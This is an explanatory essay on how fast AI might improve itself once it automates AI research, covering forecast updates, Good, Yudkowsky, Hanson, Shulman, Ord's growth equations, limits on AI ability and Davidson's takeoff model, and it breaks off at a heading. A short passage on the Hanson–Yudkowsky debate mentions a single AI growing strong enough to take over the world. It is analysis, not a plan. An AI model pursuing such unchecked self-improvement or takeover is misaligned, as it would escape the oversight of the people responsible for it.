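The group also compares events with its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. An exchange on the blog Second Thoughts includes the objection that this average consists mostly of measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, the measure closest to the mechanism of an intelligence explosion, was at only 17% of the predicted value. The reply was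 that AI companies' revenue, which also reflects real usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a higher standard than AGI.

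Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

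A change this large needs good evidence, and outsiders can't examine most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI would account for less than a 1.3-fold acceleration, and much of the reason for moving the date into 2027 would disappear.

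## The theory of AI that builds better AI

Trends in computing power and the length of tasks AI can complete can suggest when AGI might arrive, but they are a poor guide to progress after that, because AI would then be doing the research that drives them. People were arguing about this feedback loop long before anyone could observe it. They have mostly disagreed about how much each AI could improve the next and how long each round would take.

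### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote about the idea at least three times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Good (1962) described a route to such a machine, in which the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, but a small further increase in cost would produce "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design.

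*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, contains the best-known version of the theory. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they quote the sentence, though Gizmodo includes it.

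Good's 1965 argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it doesn't cover the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence. The ability to design a better machine also does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but even if the series continues forever, the machines never get more than about 21% better than the first.

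The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", the claim that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the thesis is true, the gains do not shrink, but someone has to show that it is true.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated AI self-improvement as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability an AI gains by spending its ability on improving itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1.

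In Fermi's reactor the neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The example is useful because it separates the gain per round from the time each round takes, though Yudkowsky did not claim that AI resembles uranium.

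He described three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain requires exponentially more work. If ability grows as the base-10 logarithm of the work, an AI that does a million units of work gains 6 units of ability. Adding those 6 units to the next million units of work changes the result by less than one part in a hundred thousand, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. In this case, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one copy would.

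In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Growth speeds up smoothly, and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and each round is short, because an AI can rewrite its own software or obtain more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

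Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, mainly because of evidence from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving the brain did not seem to become drastically harder. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and as brains evolved to work more efficiently, a smaller one could have done the same thinking with less. Brains still grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that extra thinking remained worth the energy.

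Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure. A self-improving AI would apply more pressure as it became smarter, so Yudkowsky reasoned that the same returns on that pressure would make its intelligence grow at an increasing speed. He predicted "bottleneck or breakthrough", meaning that a self-improving AI would either get stuck or take off, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between. An optimising compiler, which is a program that makes other programs run faster, is an example of getting stuck. If someone applies it to itself, it becomes faster once and then has nothing left to improve.

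The evolutionary evidence is evidence against a barrier just below human intelligence. It provides little evidence about the difficulty above that level or the difficulty for engineers, and Yudkowsky accepted that the difficulty curves for evolution and engineering almost certainly differ. The narrow range between stalling and running away has also turned out wider than one would expect from his account. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI has sped up research there substantially without doing either. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about AI improving itself without outside help, and Anthropic's systems still work with human researchers.

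### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog they shared and again in person in 2011. They called the disputed event "foom". Hanson took it to mean that a single AI would grow within about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world, a gain of over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky rejected those numbers. He expected the AI to take some years to reach the critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before developing nanotechnology. He also wrote that his argument would work just as well if foom took two years.

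Hanson doubted the mathematics of the loop. In a real economy, he argued, dozens of factors speed each other up, and the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. If someone models only two factors that help each other and leaves out diminishing returns, the equations can easily produce infinite growth. For a foom to happen, the loop has to be much stronger than everything that dampens it.

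Yudkowsky pointed to the many visible flaws in human thinking as evidence that AI could go well beyond it. Hanson replied that someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Yudkowsky thought scientists waste so much effort on red herrings and silly ideas that removing the waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. That figure was a guess, and Hanson's reply still applies, because people can know that waste exists without knowing how to remove it.

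Hanson's third reason was that most innovation comes from many small improvements, and that growth has sped up greatly only three times in the past few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He expected AI's abilities to come mainly from accumulated knowledge and computing power, with clever new designs adding little.

In 2011 Hanson agreed that growth could become very fast across the whole world, but he doubted that one project would outrun everyone else. Hanson (2023), in *AI Risk Again*, held the same view after the release of ChatGPT. He expected the world economy to go through a transition lasting about a decade, some time in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months instead of every fifteen years as it does now. He wrote that for a local foom, in which one project does outrun the rest, a venture would have to keep its key innovation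 from all the others, and its AI would have to be far smarter in most important areas and able to coordinate its own enormous operations.

Judging by language models, Hanson was mostly right about where powerful AI comes from. Large companies built these models with huge amounts of data and hardware, whereas in 2011 Yudkowsky was imagining a first working prototype on a 2 GHz processor. But takeoff could still be fast, since a large company can run the same self-improvement loop with far more computing power than a small project.

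### Shulman's comparison of inputs and outputs

Carl Shulman proposed a way to replace some of these analogies with data. In June 2023 he told Patel that people should compare how fast a technology improves with how fast the labour needed to improve it grows. His main example came from the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Over the period it covers, the computing power that a dollar buys rose a million-fold, while the labour devoted to improving it rose 18-fold. In doublings,

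log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 and log₂(18) ≈ 4.2.

Shulman took the 18-fold rise as evidence that progress need not stop, though people often cite it for the opposite conclusion. Computing power doubled nearly five times for each doubling of labour, so each doubling of computing power needed only about 16% more labour than the one before.

Twice the computing power can run twice as many AI workers, whereas better chips did not create more chip designers. If AI did all the work, each doubling of computing power would double the labour available, but the next doubling would need only 16% more labour than the last. It would therefore take 58% as long (1.16 ÷ 2). Shulman added that if the work needs other inputs that do not grow, they eventually become a bottleneck.

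Counting copies probably understates the gain. Shulman called the count a lower bound, because developers could also use some of the computing power to train larger and more capable models. He imagined the largest models working as researchers and managers, with many smaller ones doing the easy tasks.

### Why software comes first

Although his best data were about chips, Shulman expected the explosion to start with software. A better algorithm can run immediately on every chip a company already has, while a new chip design takes months to produce and improves only the chips made afterwards.

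Shulman had weaker evidence for software. He cited work by Tamay Besiroglu and collaborators showing that the number of researchers took several years to double, while algorithmic efficiency doubled in less time. He guessed that each doubling of software efficiency takes 25–35% more effort than the last. He warned that some apparent software progress comes from more computing power, which lets researchers run more experiments and train larger models. That part would not continue on a fixed stock of chips, however many AI researchers a company had.

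### Why it might start before AGI

Shulman thought the explosion would begin while AI still had obvious weaknesses, because the size of its contribution to research matters most. If AI contributes as much as the human staff do, software efficiency might double every four months instead of every eight, and the resulting AI would contribute even more.

AI can reach that point without matching people at everything, because it is cheap enough to use in very large quantities. A company might replace one worker by running a weak model thousands of times and taking a majority vote among its answers. It could also have AI write a billion programming problems with automatic tests, which no company would hire people to do, and train the next model on them.

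Shulman said that AI that equalled people in every respect would be "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". Factories were making tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. If each chip could do the work of 40 existing researchers, by working around the clock at the level of the best of them, the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Yudkowsky also thought that an intelligence explosion could start with AI far less capable than Good had assumed.

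Patel doubted that partial automation would help much, since a few exceptional researchers seem to be behind many of the breakthroughs. Shulman partly agreed and compared the problem to self-driving cars. A car with ten times the human accident rate saves a driver's wages but adds more than that in insurance costs, so it is useless until it is nearly as good as a human driver. The more AI research resembles driving, the more of the gains from automating it come only near full AGI. To the extent that it doesn't, part of the intelligence explosion happens before AGI, and progress is already fast when the takeoff begins.

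### The condition for acceleration

Shulman's comparison fits into a standard equation for the growth of ideas, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers apply it to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because ideas get harder to find as A rises. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

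growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β).

With a fixed human workforce, growth slows as A rises. To keep it steady, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, which means that λ times the number of doublings of L equals β times the number of doublings of A. The ratio

r = λ/β

is therefore the number of times A doubles for each doubling of labour, as long as growth is steady. In the chip data it is about 4.8. If λ is 1, r is also the number of times A eventually doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

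Now let AI supply all the labour. On a stock of computing power C, the amount of labour is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this gives

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

If C stays fixed, growth speeds up when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above 1. If r is below 1, each improvement adds fewer researchers than the next one requires, and growth slows.

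When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The following table illustrates this, assuming that the first doubling takes 12 months, and is not a forecast. The last row corresponds to Shulman's guess that each doubling requires about 30% more effort.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total for a 16-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 63 months |
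| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 35 months |
| 2.6 | 12 months | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 28 months |

A lower λ makes the doubling times change more gradually. With r at 1.5 and λ at 0.5, successive doublings take 12, 10.7, 9.5 and 8.5 months. But changing λ alone cannot turn acceleration into deceleration.

The growth rate depends on the amount of research labour at the start as well as on r, so r = 1 is not the line between a fast takeoff and a slow one, as people sometimes assume. If automation suddenly multiplied research labour by ten, and λ were 1, the first doubling would take 1.2 months instead of 12. Even at r = 0.8, a 16-fold gain would then take just over six months. Progress could therefore slow down steadily after automation and still be far faster than anything before it. The value of r matters most for how long the rapid progress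 lasts.

### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

After the substitution, the full equation has the form dA/dt = kA^p, where

p = 1 + λ − β.

Ord calls this exponent r, which invites confusion with λ/β. The two numbers pass 1 together, when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | p = 1 + λ − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
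| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.17 |

A grows exponentially when p is 1 and hyperbolically when p is above 1. Hyperbolic growth becomes infinite at a definite date, called a vertical asymptote or singularity. In the toy case with r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into about 58 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to literally become infinite. The equation must stop being accurate before that date, though it could still describe much of the growth leading up to it.

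Ord's first result is that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching an asymptote. If A grows at a rate f(A), where f can be any function rather than just kA^p, then a small increase dA takes time dA/f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is therefore the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity, and there is an asymptote only if that integral is finite.

Take f(A) = A log A. The growth rate is log A, which rises with A, so growth is faster than exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases without limit, if extremely slowly. Reaching infinity therefore takes forever. The solution is

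A(t) = A₀^(e^t),

an exponential of an exponential. If A rises from 10 to 100 in some period, it reaches 10,000 after another period of the same length and 100 million after a third.

Such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number, for example by learning a little from the others. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had also thought this form more plausible than one with an asymptote. Ord concedes that growth takes this form only under a narrow range of conditions, and that a modest increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would push it outside that range. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round takes.

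### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker has a similar delay. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. That delay is too short to matter, but a generation of AI might take months.

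Suppose that each generation adds A² to A, starting from 10. The sequence runs 10, 110, 12,210 and then about 149 million. Every number in it is finite, and only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period if the generation time is fixed or never falls below some minimum. A therefore cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvements are. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², starting from the same value, reaches infinity after a tenth of the first generation.

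An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, for a total of four years. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that ideas never get harder to find.

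Ord proves that A has an asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit as the generations continue. Beyond these conditions, the size of each improvement hardly matters. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite and there is no asymptote, even if every generation multiplies A by an enormous factor. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and there is an asymptote even if each generation adds only 1/n to A.

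Ord thinks the time between AI generations is very unlikely to approach zero. An AI might redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the process. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI can probably shorten each of these times, but only down to some minimum.

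A minimum generation time prevents A from reaching infinity in finite time, but it still allows a fast takeoff. In the toy case with r = 1.5, if each generation doubles A and takes at least three months, the first six doublings take about 44 months, and after that A doubles every three months. By month 59, just after A would have reached infinity under the original equation, it has risen about 2,000-fold.

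Ord expects a similar sequence, in which growth starts as exponential at the speed of human research. It becomes faster than exponential while AI shortens the generation time, then settles into a much faster exponential once that time stops falling. Finally, it levels off as A approaches some ceiling. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

This limits what anyone can learn by watching the early stages. If AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued forever, the curve would have no asymptote, though many people would mistake its early part for a hyperbola. Measuring r over some range gives evidence for an explosion if r is above 1 and against one if it is below, but r may change as AI improves. Ord therefore suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times,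 especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

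## How far above human ability AI could go

A fast feedback loop produces superintelligence only if AI can go far beyond the human level. A company can exceed human ability by running more copies of an AI, running each copy faster, or building an AI that thinks better. The first two follow fairly directly from having more chips or more efficient software. Better thinking is much harder to predict, because nobody has observed a mind far above the best humans in every field.

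### Copies and speed

In 2023 Shulman told Patel that AI could become "wildly super intelligent" without a large improvement in the quality of its thinking. In his scenario, tens of millions of chips each do the work of 40 researchers. A factor of four comes from working all 168 hours of the week, and the remaining factor of ten has to come from skill and concentration. A model can study every published book, and it could have the equivalent of a thousand years' experience with one programming tool.

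Even without that factor of ten, longer hours and copying alone would let 20 million chips do the work of 80 million people. That is at least 800 times the tens of thousands of researchers Shulman counted.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reach a similar number from the text that models generate. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about 10^13 tokens a day, and on a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 5 × 10^5 tokens for up to a day's work. Dividing gives

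10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. They assume that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. If it has to reason at greater length, the low end is more realistic, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

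Companies already use copies on a large scale. The roughly 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours worked a total of 880,000 hours, as many as a person works in 440 years, though nobody knows how many years of human work they replaced.

Chan and colleagues warn that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Running more copies of an AI also helps little when each step of a problem depends on the one before, though running it faster does help. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that AI able to automate AI research would work about 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt multiplies 3 for working without rest, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination and 2 for using a cheaper, faster model where possible, then rounds down from 60. At that speed, AI could do a year's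 thinking in about a week.

Millions of tireless experts working at such speeds would be superhuman at any task that is hard mainly because it takes so much time or labour. They might still fail at a problem that needs an idea none of them could have.

### The data ceiling

There is also reason to expect AI to think better than humans. Demski thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen objected that models learn mostly from human writing. Demski replied that companies had changed their training methods twice in four years, and that each change had raised the limit on what models could do.

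The original GPT models learned only to imitate text. Such a model can at best match what people can write in large quantities.

For ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI added training on human ratings. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The language model is now limited by what people can judge, which is often higher than what they can write, as with people who can recognise a good novel but couldn't write one. In practice the limit is lower, because raters work quickly and the second model learns their judgement imperfectly.

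With o1 in 2024, OpenAI added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, so the model learns from its own successful attempts. No person has to be able to solve the problem or judge the reasoning, so neither of the earlier limits applies. Demski thought progress was now limited by what can be tested, and tests can measure performance far above the human level.

Board games provide a clear precedent. Shulman pointed out to Patel that AlphaGo first learned from human games of Go, while its successor AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. Its opponent always matched its skill, which made learning efficient, and it eventually trained on better games than any human had played.

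Language models might not benefit in the same way. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes an unresolved debate about whether training on checkable answers teaches new abilities. If researchers let the original model try a problem often enough, it catches up with the trained one. For example, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. Training might raise its success rate to one in two, which is extremely useful, but the model would only be more likely to find a solution it could already find.

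*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model receives no reward for a problem it never solves, so it learns nothing from the problems that most need new ways of reasoning. The paper proposes a curriculum to get around this. It separates problems the model can already solve from those it barely solves and those it never solves. Once training has made the barely solvable problems easy, the model may be able to solve some of those it never solved before.

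The finding about repeated attempts is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it first appears. A program that plays random moves would also eventually produce a perfect game of Go, but AlphaZero was still a huge advance on random play. How much training adds depends on how many attempts the original model needs. If it needs a thousand, training has mostly saved computing power, but if it needs more than anyone could ever run, training has in practice created an ability.

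### The dispute over originality

Benson-Tilsen had another objection, which better training on checkable answers would not remove. He argued that people form most of their concepts themselves, or "originarily", even when other people already have those concepts. For example, a child works out what a chair is and only later attaches the word to it. Models, in his view, mostly take over concepts that people have already formed.

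Text is a poor source for learning how to form concepts, because writers leave out most of the process. A mathematician publishes the proof but omits the false starts, the discarded combinations of ideas, and the small habits of thought that ruled them out. Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind requires several deep ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found them through an immense search, and AI researchers have few of them.

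Demski replied that models are already slightly original. When Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, it could sometimes infer the function and write out its code. Benson-Tilsen was not impressed, because the model only had to attach a name to elements it already had.

They disagreed in a similar way about how much data models need. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, researchers trained models on about as much text as a person encounters, and the models reached roughly the level of GPT-2. Demski thought this showed that models don't fundamentally need enormous amounts of data, since the competitors had small budgets and a leading company might do much better. Benson-Tilsen saw the same result as models doing far worse than people with the same data.

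Demski also argued that an intelligence explosion doesn't need much originality from AI. If AI does the laborious parts of research, people have more time to think creatively and find new methods faster. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would make the important research more than about twice as fast. He argued that most researchers never have a deep enough idea and the best have a few in a lifetime, so ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many of these ideas.

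Demski and Benson-Tilsen both identified the crux as whether the networks and training data that companies would have in the next few years contain the important parts of human intelligence. Demski expected that they would, and put the chance of fast, unbounded self-improvement by 2029 at around 50%. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030.

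In 2026, models found mathematical proofs that no person had found, which settles part of this argument. They could not have copied these proofs, so human writing did not limit their ability to solve problems. Demski had understood Benson-Tilsen to expect that the models of 2027 would know all the research papers but be unable to write a new one, and this is already false in mathematics.

But these results come mostly from a field where a program or an expert can check the answer. They therefore support Demski's claim about training on checkable answers, but are much weaker evidence about work that needs judgement, such as the test designs that METR's staff found useless. They are also ambiguous evidence of originality, because people had posed the problems and supplied most of the concepts. A better test would be whether mathematicians adopt concepts that models invent, but it is too early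 to know whether they will.

### What more efficiency buys

The growth equation for AI research can't be used to work out how clever AI could become either, because its variable A measures efficiency. Ord points out that the equation therefore describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. It would still hold if all the AIs doing the research were exactly as clever as the first.

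Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best plan presumably includes some of both. But intelligence is hard to put into the equation because it has no agreed unit. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the standard rating scale. Elo is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds, and there is nothing in chess that makes one measure more correct than the other.

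A measure can even go to infinity while ability stays finite. If a system fails less and less often, the average time between its failures may grow without limit, but this only means that its reliability has reached 100%. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon. An infinite horizon would show perfect reliability on a fairly narrow range of computer tasks, and the system might still be poor at learning on the job or having new ideas. Unlimited effective compute might also fail to produce superhuman ability in fields where no program can rate the answers.

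Chan and colleagues separate two kinds of efficiency that the equation combines. More efficient inference means running the same AI with less computing power, which directly allows more copies. More efficient training means getting a more capable AI from the same computing power. To apply the equation to training, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the efficiency gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could underestimate the effect if one brilliant researcher can achieve more than any number of ordinary ones.

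In an article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates how AI ability grows with effective compute, while warning that the estimate is unusually speculative. In this estimate, each tenfold increase in effective compute gives AI about 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and 1.2 standard deviations of skill. A standard deviation measures the spread of ability within a profession, and the best person in a profession of two million is about five standard deviations above the median. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute will increase tenfold six times in the first year after AI fully automates AI research.

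| | At full automation | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill in most research fields | 1 standard deviation below the best human | 6 above the best human |

In the last row, the gap between AI and the best human is slightly larger than the gap between the best human and the median member of the profession. Greenblatt estimated the skill gain partly from exams, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models show a similar gain per step in competitive programming and mathematics.

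This is reasonable evidence about how quickly models cross the human range on tests, but poor evidence about work that no exam covers or about ability above the human range, where there are no people to compare models with. Greenblatt also expects the value of extra skill to differ between fields. The best AI researchers accomplish far more than typical ones, which suggests that further skill would be valuable in AI research, but the benefit of extra skill could fall sharply just above the best human level.

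### Estimating the size of a software explosion

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, asked how much progress software alone could deliver after AI takes over AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, they ran a simulation many times with different assumptions about the initial acceleration, the rising difficulty of further improvements and the distance to the limits of efficiency. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

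For comparison, METR's time horizon rose from a few minutes to about 12 hours in the roughly three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A second jump of that size, starting from AI that already matches the best AI researchers, would probably produce superintelligence in at least some fields. The more likely result in this estimate is therefore dramatic, but well short of the stories in which AI makes decades of progress in a few weeks.

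Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could become between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its limits. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, that is about 6 to 16 years of progress. If the limit is only 6 orders of magnitude away, software alone can't deliver ten years of progress, however fast it improves.

This is also the least certain of their assumptions. The author responsible for it explained in an online discussion of the paper that it came from asking people how AI could become more efficient than the brain and having them guess the size of each gain. The author agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make extremely large explosions more likely. The 20% is therefore less certain than the 60%, and could easily be too low.

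Ord lists several points at which an intelligence explosion might stop. Even the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than other software running on the same chips, and even the best silicon chip may be far from the physical limits of computing. The available data may lack information about many subjects, especially knowledge that people can't put into words. Progress might also stop earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started the explosion. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels of ability, and both could fall far short of perfect reasoning.

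### Limits outside the computer

Better thinking can't replace every observation. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and couldn't predict some chaotic systems. In AI research, an AI can change a program, run it and see within hours whether it works better. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect that progress may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier and more expensive. Such feedback would give an AI less to learn from while it is becoming good at biology, and would make it wait for results once it is good.

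Chan and colleagues therefore think AI could be superhuman in fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it is superhuman in general. They add that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, because companies would still have to run experiments, find suppliers of specialised materials and comply with regulations.

Ordinary business has some of the same problems, since customers and suppliers react unpredictably and the effects of a bad decision may take months to appear. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes attempts to measure how well AI handles these problems, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between tidy and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

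Shulman thought physical limits would delay a superintelligence less than many people assume. He told Patel that the world made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year but more than 60 million cars. If a car weighs about 1.4 tonnes, a year's cars contain enough material for a billion robots of 84 kilograms each. American factories converted to military production within several years during the Second World War, without AI. Until there were enough robots, AI could direct human workers through headsets, so that untrained people could do skilled work. Shulman expected the number of robots to double in less than a year at first, and later within months.

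He supported this with rough cost calculations that nobody has tested. Factories also need mines, power stations and building permits, any of which could delay them. Even if he is right, robots would solve only the shortage of labor and equipment. With them, a superintelligence could run many more experiments at once, but a five-year drug trial would still take five years unless a simulation became good enough to replace it.

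## A 2023 simulation of the speed of takeoff

An equation for research output can show whether AI progress would speed up, but estimating how many years takeoff would last also requires figures for spending, chips and the share of research that AI can do. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt of 2023. He shared a draft report in January and summarised its lessons in a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Open Philanthropy published the report in June. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the website that Epoch built for the report, where anyone can change the inputs and see how the forecast changes.

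Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI, but Davidson started earlier, with AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He asked how many years would pass before AI could automate the rest. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Workers earn about half of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion, so AI at the 20% threshold could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

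Davidson admitted that the 20% starting threshold was fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars could meet a 5% threshold, and by the time AI reached 50% it might already have transformed the world.

### The distance

The calculation treats takeoff as a journey:

takeoff time = distance ÷ average speed.

The distance is the gap in effective compute between the two kinds of AI. Like Bio Anchors, the model assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median guess was 10^36 FLOP. His best guess for the gap was 4 orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% mark at 10^32 FLOP, but he thought anything from 1 to 8 was plausible. He drew on several kinds of weak evidence.

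| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size | about 5 |
| Brain size | A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a tenfold larger one might add 120; a tenfold larger model needs about 100 times the training | about 2 |
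| Length of training examples | Some tasks might need only ten-second examples, and others month-long ones | more than 5 |
| Weakness of existing AI | Even 300 times more training would probably not have brought the AI of the time to 20% | less than 9 |

He also accounted for how hard it is to automate part of a job, since the tasks depend on one another and companies usually need decades to reorganise work around a new machine. If AI improves too fast for companies to do this, a system that can take over a fifth of a job may be only slightly easier to build than one that can take over the whole job, which makes the gap between them smaller.

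In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of the draft objected to how Davidson combined these estimates. The gap should run from the easiest work for AI to the hardest. Comparing people with different brain sizes misses most of that range, because AI is far better at some tasks than others. The brain figure is therefore a lower bound, and so is the figure from language models. If one lower bound is 2 and another is 5, the gap is at least 5, and averaging them makes no sense. This is a good objection, and it implies a slower takeoff than Davidson estimated.

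### The speed

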